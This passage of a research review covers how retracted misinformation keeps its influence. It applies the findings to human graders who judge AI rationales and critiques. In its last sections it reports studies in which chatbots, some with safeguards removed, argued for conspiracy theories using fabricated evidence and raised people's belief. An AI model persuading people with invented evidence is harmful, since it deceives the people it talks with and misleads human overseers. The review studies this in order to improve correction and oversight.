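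When no other cause is known, a correction can at least explain how the mistake happened. Connor Desai and Reimers describe a 1994 study by Bush, Johnson and Seifert that tested this with the warehouse fire. Some readers learned that the storeroom had contained coffee and soda cans, and others that a delivery of paint and gas had been expected but never arrived. Both explanations worked better than a plain correction but less well than giving another cause for the fire. An emphatic statement that no paint or gas had ever been on the premises worked worse than the plain correction, perhaps because it left readers wondering why anyone had reported the materials.

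Connor Desai and Reimers tested the idea again with 312 people and found no such benefit. One group read no correction. The others read a plain correction, a correction saying that an employee had mistaken other containers for paint and gas, or a correction saying that an employee had lied. Compared with no correction, all three reduced references to paint and gas by almost the same amount (*d* = 0.98, 1.02 and 1.01).

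People who were given an explanation of the mistake were less likely than those given the plain correction to still think that the storeroom had contained flammable materials (*d* = 0.55). But they blamed paint and gas for the fire about as often as the other group did. Correcting their belief about what was in the room apparently did not fully correct their beliefs about what had burned.

Explaining a correction can also confuse people. In a pilot with 45 participants, only 40% of those who read that the employee had made a mistake and 21% of those who read that the employee had lied noticed and understood the correction, compared with 90% of those who read the plain version. Some doubted the employee had lied. Others thought the employee had mistaken paint and gas for soda and coffee, which reverses the correction. The groups had only 10 to 14 people, and clearer wording removed most of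 the problem in the main experiment.

The same two researchers later repeated the comparison with 365 readers. Again, explaining the error as a mistake or a lie had no detectable effect beyond saying that the claim was false. They then added a story with the same structure about a van crash, in which the false claim was that the driver had been drinking. The story made a detectable difference, but the type of correction still did not. Depending on the correction, 50% to 81% of readers of the fire story used the false cause at least once while acknowledging that it had been corrected, compared with 18% to 25% for the van crash. These groups had only about 20 people each, and the new version of the fire story included a line naming flammable substances as a common cause of industrial fires, which may have prompted some of the answers. In the larger experiment, which did not include that line,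 the range for the fire story was 23% to 28%.

These results qualify the common advice to make corrections detailed. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* summarizes research in which refutations worked better than bare retractions, and long refutations appeared to work better than one-sentence ones. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Counterarguments Are Critical to Debunking Misinformation*, Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a co-author of the 2017 meta-analysis, calls simple denials and brief explanations "largely ineffective". Her claim is too strong for the warehouse fire scenario, where a plain correction had an effect of about one standard deviation. The meta-analysis found that more detailed corrections were associated with larger debunking effects, but also with greater persistence of the misinformation. So the content of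 a correction probably matters more than its length. Readers benefit from learning what really happened, but seem to benefit little from learning why someone got it wrong.

### Trust, timing and what the claim implies

Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the misinformation, and worse when the misinformation came from a credible source or had been repeated several times. When people hear someone withdraw their own claim, they have less reason to wonder which of two people is right. An AI critic lacks this advantage when it is separate from the system whose answer it criticizes. The corrector's credibility also mattered in the experiment by Hey and colleagues, provided readers knew the source in advance.

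The evidence on timing seems contradictory unless we separate the delay between a claim and its correction from the delay between the correction and the final judgment. Johnson and Seifert found that readers made as many inferences from the false claim when the correction came immediately as when it came later in the story. This counts against the idea that late corrections fail because readers have more conclusions to undo. Walter and Tukachinsky did find that corrections were weaker after a time lag, but the lags in the studies they analyzed can be far longer than the few messages between the claim and correction in the fire story. A delay after the correction gives people time to forget it, as in the month-long experiment by Swire-Thompson and colleagues.

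Many false claims are implied rather than stated. Readers of the fire story learn that paint and gas were in the closet, but are left to infer that these fed the fire and that someone was careless. A message that the closet was empty directly contradicts what they read, but they have to revise their inferences themselves. In the main experiment by Connor Desai and Reimers, the plain correction had a larger effect on what people thought the storeroom contained (*d* = 1.49) than on how often they blamed the materials (*d* = 0.98). This suggests that implied claims are harder to correct, but the two effects aren't strictly comparable because the first was measured with one question and the second with seven. A proper test would be to state the same false cause outright to some readers and only imply it to others.

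Warning people in advance helps less than correcting them afterwards. Walter and Murphy report a correlation of 0.16 for forewarnings and 0.38 for rebuttals. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* found that even a warning that described the continued influence effect in detail only reduced it. A general instruction that AI rationales can be wrong is therefore unlikely to protect graders on its own.

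### When the retracted claim has no detectable influence

The effect appears much less reliably when people judge a person instead of explaining an event. In *Did he or didn't he?*, Mickelberg and colleagues ran three experiments with about 300 participants each. Participants read 27 statements about a man called John, most of them neutral, such as that he liked to sing in the car. Some participants also read that he had done something bad, and some of them later read a retraction. Because a claim that fits the rest of a story should be harder to remove, the researchers added a statement that fitted each accusation. In the experiment about an affair, for example, John visited a marriage therapist.

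The table shows differences from the control group, which read a neutral statement instead of the accusation. Likability scores run from 1 to 7, and inference scores, which measure how much people relied on the accusation, run from 0 to 7.

| Accusation | Likability, not retracted | Likability, retracted | Inference score, not retracted | Inference score, retracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had an affair with his best friend's wife | −0.74 | −0.15 | 3.69 | 0.23 |
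| Kicked his dog in the head | −1.51 | −0.31 | 4.22 | 0.49 |
| Cut down his neighbors' tree | −0.69 | +0.08 | 3.74 | 0.02 |

The retracted accusations of an affair and of kicking a dog both kept about 20% of their original effect on likability. Of the three experiments, only the one about the dog showed a statistically significant effect after the retraction. The dog accusation did twice as much damage to begin with, so the same share was easier to detect, and counting the results as one success out of three is therefore a little misleading. The accusation about the tree had no remaining effect on likability, and on the inference scores even the dog accusation kept only about 12% of its original effect.

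Combining the three experiments didn't settle the question. The average remaining effect was −0.13 on likability (95% confidence interval −0.35 to 0.09) and 0.25 on inferences (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.52). The researchers also tested the two null results and could not rule out an effect large enough to matter. These findings are consistent with a small effect that only sometimes reaches significance.

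Earlier work on impressions is just as mixed. Four experiments by the same group found no continued influence, as did a study in which a student was falsely said to have slapped his girlfriend. But a retracted diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression still affected how people judged a patient, and a retracted accusation still affected how supporters of the other party judged a politician. In the last two cases, the false claim matched something many participants already believed.

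The four earlier experiments may have missed an effect because participants rated John repeatedly as they read. People tend to give more weight to recent information when they rate repeatedly, and to earlier information when they rate once at the end. The repeated ratings may therefore have favored the retraction, which came late. Mickelberg and colleagues switched to ratings at the end for this reason but still found a clear effect in only one experiment, so the rating method can't be the whole explanation.

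### From news stories to arguments

Participants in these experiments have little reason to be careful. Connor Desai and Reimers paid a flat $1 for about 20 minutes of reading and answering questions, and nothing depended on being right. Participants in Laurent and colleagues' study could not reread earlier messages. Readers of a story about a fictional fire can't check anything, since the retraction is one more statement in the story. A grader may be paid for accuracy, can often reread the rationale next to the critique, and can sometimes check which is right. These differences should make residual influence smaller in AI review, at least when the grader has the time and knowledge to check.

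The laboratory questions also differ from a grader's task, which is to judge directly whether an answer is right. When someone asks what could have caused the explosions, paint and gas cylinders may be the only specific answer in the story, and a reader can mention them without believing they were the cause. In the experiment by Madsen and colleagues, people used a retracted claim to answer comprehension questions even though they rated it as improbable when asked directly. Large effects on inference questions may therefore overstate the effect on a grader's rating, but be a better guide to what the grader later writes or decides using the same understanding of the problem.

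A refutation also leaves a smaller gap in a multiple-choice question, because the other options remain after the grader rejects one, whereas readers of the fire story may have no other explanation. A wrong proof or a wrong diagnosis of a software bug is more like the fire story, because a critic can show that it fails without knowing the right answer.

Other differences could make the influence stronger. The news stories usually contain one false sentence, but a persuasive rationale may contain several connected steps, and a critique may refute only one. The grader also has to think through the argument to assess it, which a newspaper reader doesn't have to do.

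Prior knowledge may matter more than any of this. Walter and Murphy found that corrections worked much better against misinformation constructed for an experiment (a correlation of 0.48) than against real-world misinformation (0.14). Grading a claim about an unfamiliar short story is like the experimental case, because the grader has no earlier opinion and the rationale supplies most of what they believe. An expert reading an argument for a position already popular in their field is closer to the real-world case, so laboratory studies that use stories probably underestimate how hard it is to correct that expert.

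## Discredited evidence, self-made explanations and anchors

Before graders see a critique of a rationale, they have often used it to reach a verdict, and they may also have entered a score or written a sentence defending that verdict. People who read a news story about a fire have usually done little with the false claim before it is retracted. Three older lines of research come closer to the grader's situation. They cover people who formed beliefs from invented evidence, people who saw numbers they knew to be arbitrary, and mock jurors who heard evidence that a judge then told them to ignore.

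### Invented feedback

*Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two experiments with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of social sensitivity, and the experimenters told them that they had done well or badly. The experimenters had chosen this feedback at random in advance, and afterwards they told the participants so.

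Participants understood and accepted that the feedback was false, but it still strongly influenced how they rated their ability and their future performance. In the second experiment, observers who watched the whole session, including the debriefing, also kept their first impressions of the participants, so the effect can't come only from people protecting their pride.

Ross and colleagues also tested a fuller debriefing, which explained that impressions can outlast the evidence for them. This generally removed the participants' false beliefs about themselves. It worked better than the advance warnings about continued influence, perhaps because people could apply the explanation to a belief they had already formed. The equivalent in AI review would be to tell graders, along with the critique, that the answer may still seem plausible because of what they concluded from the rationale.

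### Explaining the evidence before losing it

Graders often have to justify their verdicts in writing. In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) tested what happens when people explain a piece of evidence just before learning that it is worthless.

In their first experiment, 60 Stanford students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter and saw how each had chosen between a risky and a cautious option in five dilemmas. For half the students, the successful firefighter preferred risk, and for the other half he preferred caution. Every student wrote a one-page explanation of the pattern. Two thirds of them then learned that the experimenters had invented information to create the pattern, had shown other students the opposite pattern, and did not know the true relationship. A control group of ten more students saw no cases.

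All 70 students then estimated how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters would choose the risky option. Among students who did not yet know the cases were invented, those who had seen the successful risk-taker expected successful firefighters to choose it 51.8 percentage points more often than unsuccessful ones. Those who had seen the opposite pattern expected successful firefighters to choose it 14.2 points less often, so the two groups were 66 points apart. Among students who knew the cases were invented, the differences were 36.0 points more often and 1.3 points less often, a gap of about 37 points. The invented evidence had kept 57% of its effect on this measure and 71% on two others.

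Anderson and colleagues write that the beliefs survived "virtually intact", because the reduction was not statistically significant. But the groups had only 10 or 20 people each, so a reduction of 30% to 40% could easily have failed to reach significance.

The design has an advantage over most experiments on retracted news because both debriefed groups received the same kind of refutation and differed only in which invented pattern they had seen. The gap between them is therefore a form of residual influence. The design also helps answer the objection that keeping the belief may be reasonable. The researchers accept that even bad evidence can prompt someone to think of a real mechanism or remember real cases. However, similar students ended up further apart or closer together depending only on what the experimenters had made up, and successful firefighters can't be both more and less inclined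 to take risks than the students had first thought.

The second experiment, with 60 students, varied whether they wrote an explanation. Each number in the table is the average for students who saw the successful risk-taker minus the average for those who saw the opposite pattern. Zero would mean the invented evidence had no remaining effect.

| Gap between the two groups | Not debriefed, no explanation | Debriefed, no explanation | Debriefed after explaining |
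|---|---|---|---|
| Expected difference in risky choices (percentage points) | 111.4 | 53.5 | 74.3 |
| Predictions about four new trainees (each group scored from −4 to 4) | 5.2 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| Expected difference on five new dilemmas (percentage points) | 80.6 | 36.0 | 67.6 |

Students who wrote an explanation kept 67% to 84% of the original gap, depending on the measure, compared with 15% to 48% for those who wrote none. The effect of explaining was statistically significant for the three measures combined but not for the first alone, and each group had only ten people.

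Every group that wrote an explanation was also debriefed, so explaining may have strengthened the belief at the outset instead of protecting it from the debriefing. Either way, the students who had explained the evidence ended up with beliefs further from what they should have been.

The content of the explanation may also matter. Some students gave a general reason, for example that firefighters must brave danger to rescue people, or that good firefighters weigh the risks before acting. Others only restated that the successful candidate had chosen more of the risky or cautious options. In the first experiment, students who gave general reasons kept more of their belief after the debriefing. The second experiment had half as many explanations to analyze, and the link was in the same direction but weaker and not statistically significant.

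This suggests that the wording of a grader's justification could affect how well a later critique works. The critique can directly refute a justification like "the rationale quotes a line that supports this option", but it may not change a grader's theory of the story, such as "the character acts out of jealousy throughout, so this option fits".

When Anderson and colleagues interviewed the students afterwards, all of them could describe the debriefing accurately and none doubted it. They still thought the pattern they had seen was right, and considered it largely irrelevant that the two cases had been discredited. One student who had seen the case of the successful risk-taker predicted that the study would fail because nobody could be convinced that the true relationship was negative.

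The students could still think this after the debriefing, because they were told that the evidence was invented and that the experimenters didn't know the truth. A critique that shows only that a rationale is bad also leaves open the possibility that the answer is right. These percentages probably overstate what would remain after a critique that rules this out by proving the answer wrong.

### Numbers that people know are arbitrary

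In an anchoring experiment, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than a number from a wheel of fortune. Participants then guessed the percentage, and those given a low number guessed substantially lower than those given a high one.

Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, tested whether an arbitrary number can affect a judgment even when people aren't asked to compare the two. In the first of their five studies, 116 students took part in a mock quiz show. Those in the anchor groups drew a slip of paper from a bag, supposedly at random, but it always read 1,930. Some compared this number with the number of countries in the United Nations, and others with the number of doctors in the local phone book. All the students then estimated the number of countries, and those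 who had drawn 1,930 gave higher estimates than those who had drawn no number.

In the five studies, a number had this effect if people paid enough attention to it, and knowledgeable people were less susceptible. Warning people in advance did not reliably protect them. To correct for an anchor, people have to want to, and they have to know how far and in which direction it has moved them. A grader who knows that a model's stated 75% confidence is meaningless still can't tell whether to subtract 5 points or 20.

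Epley and Gilovich (2005), in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring*, argue that anchors people produce themselves influence judgment through insufficient adjustment, while anchors supplied by someone else do so through selective recall. If so, warnings and payments for accuracy should help more with self-produced anchors. The mechanism is still disputed, and *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in one direction from an anchor. A grader's own first rating is a special case, because the grader gave it as a sincere answer and may see no need to move away from it.

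Anchoring has replicated best with the standard procedure, in which people compare a quantity with the anchor before estimating it. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, lists demonstrations by several research groups, covering general knowledge, prices, probabilities, legal judgments and negotiations. The effect tends to be smaller when people don't make this comparison, and researchers disagree about whether expertise protects against it. A review form with the question "Is the model's stated confidence too high or too low?" would therefore recreate the conditions in which anchoring is most reliable.

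These experiments do not measure how much of an anchor's influence survives a refutation. Participants knew from the start that the number came from a wheel or a bag, so they never had a reason to trust it that could be refuted. But the experiments do support the prediction that a number can sway a judgment with no argument behind it. Refuting a rationale's argument could therefore leave the influence of its stated confidence in place.

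### Considering the opposite

Anderson and colleagues suspected that the debriefing failed partly because it gave students no reason to imagine the opposite relationship. They proposed asking people to explain how the opposite could be true, either after the debriefing or before they saw any evidence. Anderson and New, in *Argument availability as a mediator of social theory perseverance*, similarly suggest that people's beliefs may depend on which causal arguments come to mind most easily. Lord, Lepper and Preston proposed "considering the opposite" in 1984 as a general correction for social judgment.

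Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested whether considering the opposite reduces the effect of anchors. In their first study, experts received an anchor value and then estimated a price in a real-world setting. Listing arguments against the anchor reduced its effect. The researchers told the experts what to argue against, so the study doesn't show that people who learn the general strategy will remember to apply it.

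Their second study found that the effects of the anchor and of considering the opposite were additive, so the opposing arguments seem to have offset the anchor's pull without removing it. In AI review, such an offset might occur whether or not the first judgment was wrong. Graders who routinely list reasons against an answer may therefore become less confident in correct answers as well as wrong ones. A test of the strategy needs to include correct answers, because lower ratings for wrong answers alone could reflect general suspicion.

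### Jurors who must ignore what they heard

When a jury hears inadmissible evidence, the judge usually tells the jurors to disregard it. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and the instruction did not effectively eliminate the shift. According to the extract in Stetson University's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* (2025), the remaining effect was small but robust, and appeared for evidence favoring either side.

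Steblay and colleagues also found that evidence had more influence if a lawyer objected to it and the judge then allowed it. Similarly, if a critic attacks a sound step in a rationale and the grader rejects the attack, the rationale might become more convincing than it was before.

Giving jurors a reason for the exclusion may increase compliance, but the kind of reason matters. For evidence favoring the prosecution, instructions worked less well when the judge gave no reason or said the evidence had been obtained illegally. *Intentionally Biased* (Dietvorst and Simonsohn, 2019) describes a 1997 experiment by Kassin and Sommers in which mock jurors heard about a phone call containing a murder confession. Many jurors voted not guilty when the judge excluded the call because the recording was unreliable. Guilty votes were much more common when the judge excluded it because the police had no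 warrant.

Those jurors may have understood the evidence well. A confession recorded without a warrant is still evidence of guilt, so someone who wants the right verdict has a reason to use it. Dietvorst and Simonsohn argue that much of the apparent inability to ignore information is unwillingness. In their studies of other judgment tasks, about 70% of participants thought that using the information they "should" ignore would make them more accurate. In another study, they asked people whether they would use the correct answer to a quiz question when predicting someone else's response, then randomly revealed the answer to some of them. The answer biased only those who had wanted to use it. They then repeated the confession case with 571 mock jurors, and guilty votes fell when the judge explained the consequences of allowing searches without a warrant.

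This is encouraging for AI review, since a grader who accepts that a rationale is false has little reason to want to use it. But the firefighter experiments suggest reason for caution. The students were free to drop their theory once they knew the evidence was invented, but they kept it because it still seemed true to them.

A mock trial in *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?* (Engel, Golder and Rahal, 2024) gives a clearer idea of how much influence can remain. American participants listened to a deliberately ambiguous case about $5,200 stolen from a safe. Some also heard that an unauthorized wiretap had recorded the defendant admitting the theft. The percentages below are calculated from the odds in the paper.

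| What mock jurors heard | Guilty votes | Share of the wiretap's effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| No wiretap | 56% | – |
| Wiretap, no instruction | 94% | 100% |
| Wiretap, then an instruction to disregard it | 82% | 69% |
| Wiretap, then an explanation of why it violated the defendant's rights | 83% | 70% |
| Wiretap, then a request to make an effort because ignoring it is hard | 75% | 49% |
| Wiretap, then a bonus for matching the majority of jurors who never heard it | 75% | 51% |

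The legal explanation did no better than the bare instruction. The bonus paid people to give the judgment they would have given without the evidence, which is what a grader should do with a refuted rationale. Even so, about half the effect remained. The differences between the instructions may be due to chance, because each of those groups had only about 88 people.

No group in the experiment heard an instruction without the wiretap. The lack of such a group matters less here than it does for news corrections, because an order to ignore evidence gives no information about whether the defendant is guilty. A bigger weakness is that Engel and colleagues recruited the groups in separate waves, with different recruitment by political party, so participants were not assigned to the wiretap and baseline groups entirely at random.

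The same researchers repeatedly failed to find any effect of a defendant's criminal record on verdicts, although American courts usually exclude such evidence as prejudicial. If many studies in the meta-analysis used evidence that moved jurors only slightly, that could explain why the average remaining effect was small there but large for the wiretap.

*Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) reports the same problem. Mock jurors read about a killing in a bar fight and learned that the defendant had an old conviction. In the first study, with 322 people, explaining that old convictions are less relevant had no significant effect by itself. Only a combination of four measures had a significant effect. Jurors received that explanation, promised in advance to disregard inadmissible evidence, gave advice to future jurors, and read a defense lawyer's argument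 that the prosecution had raised the conviction because its case was weak.

In the second study, with 624 people, the odds of a guilty vote were 1.47 times as high after the standard instruction as after the full package. This difference was just significant on a one-tailed test, which can detect an effect in only one direction. However, the old conviction had not made jurors more likely to vote guilty, so there was no bias for the package to remove. The package may have made jurors more lenient in general, and the study can't show that it helped them ignore the conviction.

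Sandberg and colleagues review earlier experiments by Fein and colleagues in which a defense lawyer questioned the motives for releasing or introducing the incriminating information. Mock jurors who heard this challenge convicted at rates similar to those of jurors who had never heard the information. A critique could likewise point out that developers had trained the model to win approval, giving the grader a reason to doubt the whole rationale and not just the step the critic refutes. As with considering the opposite, a fair test would need to check whether graders also start rejecting sound rationales.

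### How the three situations compare

The table shows what information people lost, what they had already done with it, and how much it still influenced them. The percentages come from different scales and small groups, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Experiments | What was withdrawn | What people had already done | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | Feedback on their performance, revealed as random | Judged their own or someone else's ability | Substantial influence, but generally none on self-perceptions after a debriefing about perseverance |
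| Anderson and colleagues, second experiment | Two case studies, revealed as invented | Found a pattern, and in some groups explained it in writing | 15–48% without an explanation, 67–84% with one |
| Wilson and colleagues | Nothing, since people knew the number was arbitrary | Paid attention to the number and compared it with some quantity | A detectable pull on estimates, but no measure of the share remaining |
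| Engel and colleagues | Permission to use a recorded confession | Heard it as part of the case against the defendant | 49–70% |

The students who had explained the firefighter cases kept about as much of the original effect as the jurors did, or more, even though the cases were worthless as evidence once the students knew that the experimenters had invented them. The jurors had the most reason to stay influenced, because the confession was still good evidence of guilt. The explanations people have already built from a piece of evidence may therefore affect its lasting influence as much as how thoroughly someone discredits it.

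Critiques of AI rationales can resemble either kind of withdrawal. A complaint that a rationale cites no page numbers is closer to a judge's procedural ruling. The argument could still be right, so a sensible grader may keep using it. Proof that the quoted line belongs to another character gives the grader a good reason to drop the quotation, which makes it closer to the debriefing.

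## Experiments that correct AI-written falsehoods

In most experiments on retracted news and discredited evidence, researchers wrote the false claims themselves. In two recent projects, an AI system produced the falsehoods that were then corrected, which is closer to what a grader experiences. Their results seem to conflict. Readers of a misleading ChatGPT article still leaned toward its conclusion after a short debunking, but people whom a chatbot had talked into a conspiracy theory believed it less after the correction than they had at the start. Neither project had a control group that received the same correction without the falsehood, which may explain much of the apparent conflict.

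### A misleading article about economics

Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, used articles defending trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. They chose this topic because people in a pilot test tended to know the idea but had no detailed knowledge of it or firm view on it.

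In the first experiment, 603 Americans read either a 529-word article in favor of the theory, drafted by ChatGPT and edited by the researchers, or an unrelated article about a retiring radio host. Some saw a human name on the article and others saw ChatGPT's, but the name made no significant difference to the article's influence. Among those who saw ChatGPT's name, one group first read a 174-word warning that AI systems absorb human biases and sometimes state falsehoods. Another group read the article and then ChatGPT's standard disclaimer, which says only that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. After a one-minute word puzzle, everyone rated seven statements about the theory, such as that lower taxes for companies and high earners would benefit all of society.

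The warning lowered people's trust in AI-generated information, but neither the warning nor the disclaimer detectably reduced their agreement with the article. People can distrust AI writing in general and still be convinced by a particular argument if they can't see what is wrong with it. Spearing and colleagues suspected this had happened, so their second experiment added a message about the content.

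For the new article, they asked ChatGPT for misleading arguments with invented experts, statistics and quotations. Another 59 people rated 20 of these arguments, and they put the seven rated most persuasive into a 366-word article. One cited a nonexistent professor who had supposedly shown that tax incentives for technology startups raised innovation and patent filings by 30%. The control group read only three neutral sentences about economics.

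The 77-word debunking told readers that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and that the evidence was largely incorrect. It added that critics say the theory mostly benefits the wealthy, creates few jobs and does little for growth. The 301-word prior warning was longer than in the first experiment and explained that AI tools can invent studies and attach them to real or fake experts. Among the participants who saw ChatGPT's name on the article, one group read the warning first, another read the debunking afterwards, a third read both, and a fourth read neither.

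The paper gives an F statistic for each comparison between groups but rarely gives the difference in standard deviations. For two equal groups of $n$ people, that difference is approximately

$$d \approx \sqrt{\frac{2F}{n}}$$

The 620 participants formed six groups of about 103. The F for the control group versus the group that read only the article was 37.51, which gives a *d* of about 0.85. The other figures in the table were calculated the same way and do not appear in the paper.

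| What participants read | Difference from the control group (*d*, calculated) | Share of the article's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Article only | 0.85 | 100% |
| Warning, then article | 0.60 | 70% |
| Article, then debunking | 0.48 | 57% |
| Warning, article, then debunking | 0.20 | 24% |

The same method gives a reduction of 0.25 for the warning and 0.37 for the debunking. The paper reports 0.25 and 0.36, so the approximation is good enough. The shares are still uncertain, and with groups of this size, the 57% could plausibly be anything from about 30% to 85%. Only the debunking reduced agreement significantly, but its effect was not significantly different from the warning's, so the experiment doesn't show that debunking works better.

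Spearing and colleagues' conclusion that the combination eliminated the article's influence is too strong. The difference of 0.20 is not distinguishable from zero, but its 95% confidence interval, about −0.07 to 0.48, includes effects as large as the one that remained after debunking alone.

They also suggest that the warning and the debunking may have made each other more effective. A simpler explanation, that two modest effects added together, fits the numbers about as well. The separate reductions of 0.25 and 0.37 add up to 0.62, close to the 0.65 reduction from the combination.

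A grader could get a similar combination of warning and debunking by learning that a model sometimes invents sources and then reading a critique of the particular rationale. But the experiment doesn't show whether this would make graders more accurate, because nobody who got the warning or the debunking read an accurate AI article. Trust in AI-generated information fell furthest in the group that got both messages, so the combination might also have made people reject sound arguments.

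### Why 57% is not the residual influence

The control group read neither the article nor the debunking, so the 0.48 is $M_{11} - M_{00}$ in the notation of the four-group design, while residual influence is $M_{11} - M_{01}$. The difference matters because the debunking both withdrew the article's evidence and gave three criticisms of trickle-down economics, which could have lowered agreement even among people who had never seen the article.

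Suppose the debunking alone would have lowered agreement by 0.20. The residual influence would then be 0.68, or 80% of the article's effect. The combination would also have left a residual of 0.40, even though its readers ended up close to the control group. The true figure could be below 57% if the debunking alone would have raised agreement, for example by making the theory more familiar, but that seems less likely for a text that mostly criticizes the theory.

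Part of the remaining agreement may also have been reasonable. Readers learned from the debunking that "some" of the seven arguments were misleading, but not which ones, so they could not discard only the bad ones. Even a complete refutation of the evidence would have left the question open, since economists could have other reasons to support or oppose tax cuts. Similarly, a grader who reads in a critique that a rationale "contains several errors" has to guess which steps are sound.

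### Warnings about deepfakes

In experiments, warnings also failed to eliminate the influence of deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated or AI-altered videos. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, a fictional local official appeared to admit taking a bribe. Participants rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty). In the second experiment, the control group, which couldn't hear the confession, averaged −0.29. People who saw the fake without a warning averaged 2.14, and those who were first told that this particular video was a deepfake averaged 0.62. The video therefore had about 37% as much effect on the warned group as on the unwarned group. Influence remained even among people who said they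 believed the video was fake.

The warning came before the video, though, and did not refute an argument. It made the confession worthless as evidence but did not show that the official was innocent. The official was also fictional, so participants may have treated the confession as information about the story. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found the same partial effect in two experiments with 1,250 people each. A fake witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run. In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced her either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The damaging introduction lowered guilt ratings but did not make the deepfake warning work better. The warning had a larger effect when the witness seemed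 respectable, perhaps because there was more influence to remove. Among people who received both the warning and the damaging introduction, the accusation kept roughly half the effect it had on unwarned people who heard the favorable introduction.

### A chatbot argues for a conspiracy theory

A chatbot resembles an AI adviser more closely than a fixed article does, because it can adapt its case to each person's doubts. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 3,996 American adults. An earlier version, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, covered the first three, with 2,724 people.

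Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only those who rated it between 25 and 75. Participants then had a text conversation of about five minutes with a chatbot, which the researchers had randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. In every study except the third, they allowed the chatbot to invent evidence for its side. Participants rated their belief again afterwards.

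Participants who had heard the case for the theory then received a two-stage correction. First they read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and they had to confirm that they understood this. Then they talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. It had the full transcript of the first conversation, including the first chatbot's instructions, and its task was to find and rebut each false claim. They then rated their belief a third time.

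One person in the paper was initially 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behavior. That confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o argued for the theory with fabricated evidence, then fell to 10% after the correction. Most people's confidence changed much less, but the average also rose and then fell.

The table shows the first two studies. Study 1 had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. Study 2 had 814 participants and used the standard version. The last two rows are calculated from the rows above them.

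| Belief in the conspiracy theory (points out of 100) | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change after the chatbot argued for it | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| Change from then until after the correction | −19.2 | −15.4 |
| Final belief compared with the start | −5.8 | −3.2 |
| Change in people who heard only the case against it | −12.1 | −12.9 |
| Gap between the two groups at the end | 6.3 | 9.7 |
| Gap as a share of the original increase | 46% | 82% |

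The first two rows do not add up exactly to the third because the paper uses slightly different statistical methods for the separate changes. Standard safeguards made little difference. GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations in both studies.

Costello and colleagues conclude that the correction "more than undid" the false persuasion. Belief did fall below its starting level, but a refutation can do that and still leave residual influence. The experiments had no refutation-only group, but the people who heard only the case against the theory are a rough substitute. They ended 6.3 points lower than the corrected group in Study 1 and 9.7 points lower in Study 2. These gaps would measure the residual influence if both groups had received the same refutation.

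The two groups received different refutations. The chatbot arguing against the theory could choose its best arguments, address the participant's own reasons for believing, and make things up. In Study 1, fact-checking software rated about 12% of its supporting claims as false. The correcting chatbot had to rebut particular claims from the earlier conversation, so it might have spent less time on the strongest evidence against the theory as a whole. If so, the corrected group would have ended with stronger belief in the theory even if the false persuasion had no lasting effect, and the gap between the groups would overstate the residual influence.

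The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because only the corrected group learned that an AI system had probably misled them, which is a strong reason to discard everything it had told them. If the other group had received the same disclosure with its refutation, it might have ended even lower. In Study 1, the two refutations also came from different versions of GPT-4o, but that can't explain the larger gap in Study 2, where both came from the standard version. The size of the gap is therefore only weak evidence that some influence remained.

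Study 4 repeated the test with 1,272 people and four of the most advanced models at the time. When told to argue for the theory, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 lowered it by 14.0 because, in most conversations, it argued against the theory despite its instructions. The researchers report that the correction again reversed the false persuasion. This extends the result to several newer models, some of which were more persuasive than GPT-4o.

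This time the group that had heard the case against the theory also had a corrective conversation with GPT-4o, and its belief in the theory stayed down. This is evidence that a correction doesn't simply push people away from whatever they heard last. But these people had already heard a full case against the theory, so they can't serve as the missing group. A clean test would give some participants the same rebuttals without the earlier conversation, perhaps by attributing the false claims to other people.

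### Why the results point in opposite directions

The two projects used different scales, and comparing their effects in standard deviations would be misleading because Costello and colleagues excluded anyone with a strong opinion at the start. That narrowed the spread of scores, which makes each point of change look larger in those units. The direction of the results is easier to compare. People ended up above the baseline after one correction and below it after the other.

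The choice of baseline probably doesn't explain this. Spearing and colleagues compared corrected readers with a separate control group, while the conspiracy studies compared participants' beliefs before and after. But earlier experiments with the same method found almost no change in belief among people who talked to a chatbot about something unrelated, so the participants' starting beliefs should be close to what a control group would have reported at the end.

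What matters more is how strongly each correction would have affected someone who had never met the falsehood. From the definition of the retained share,

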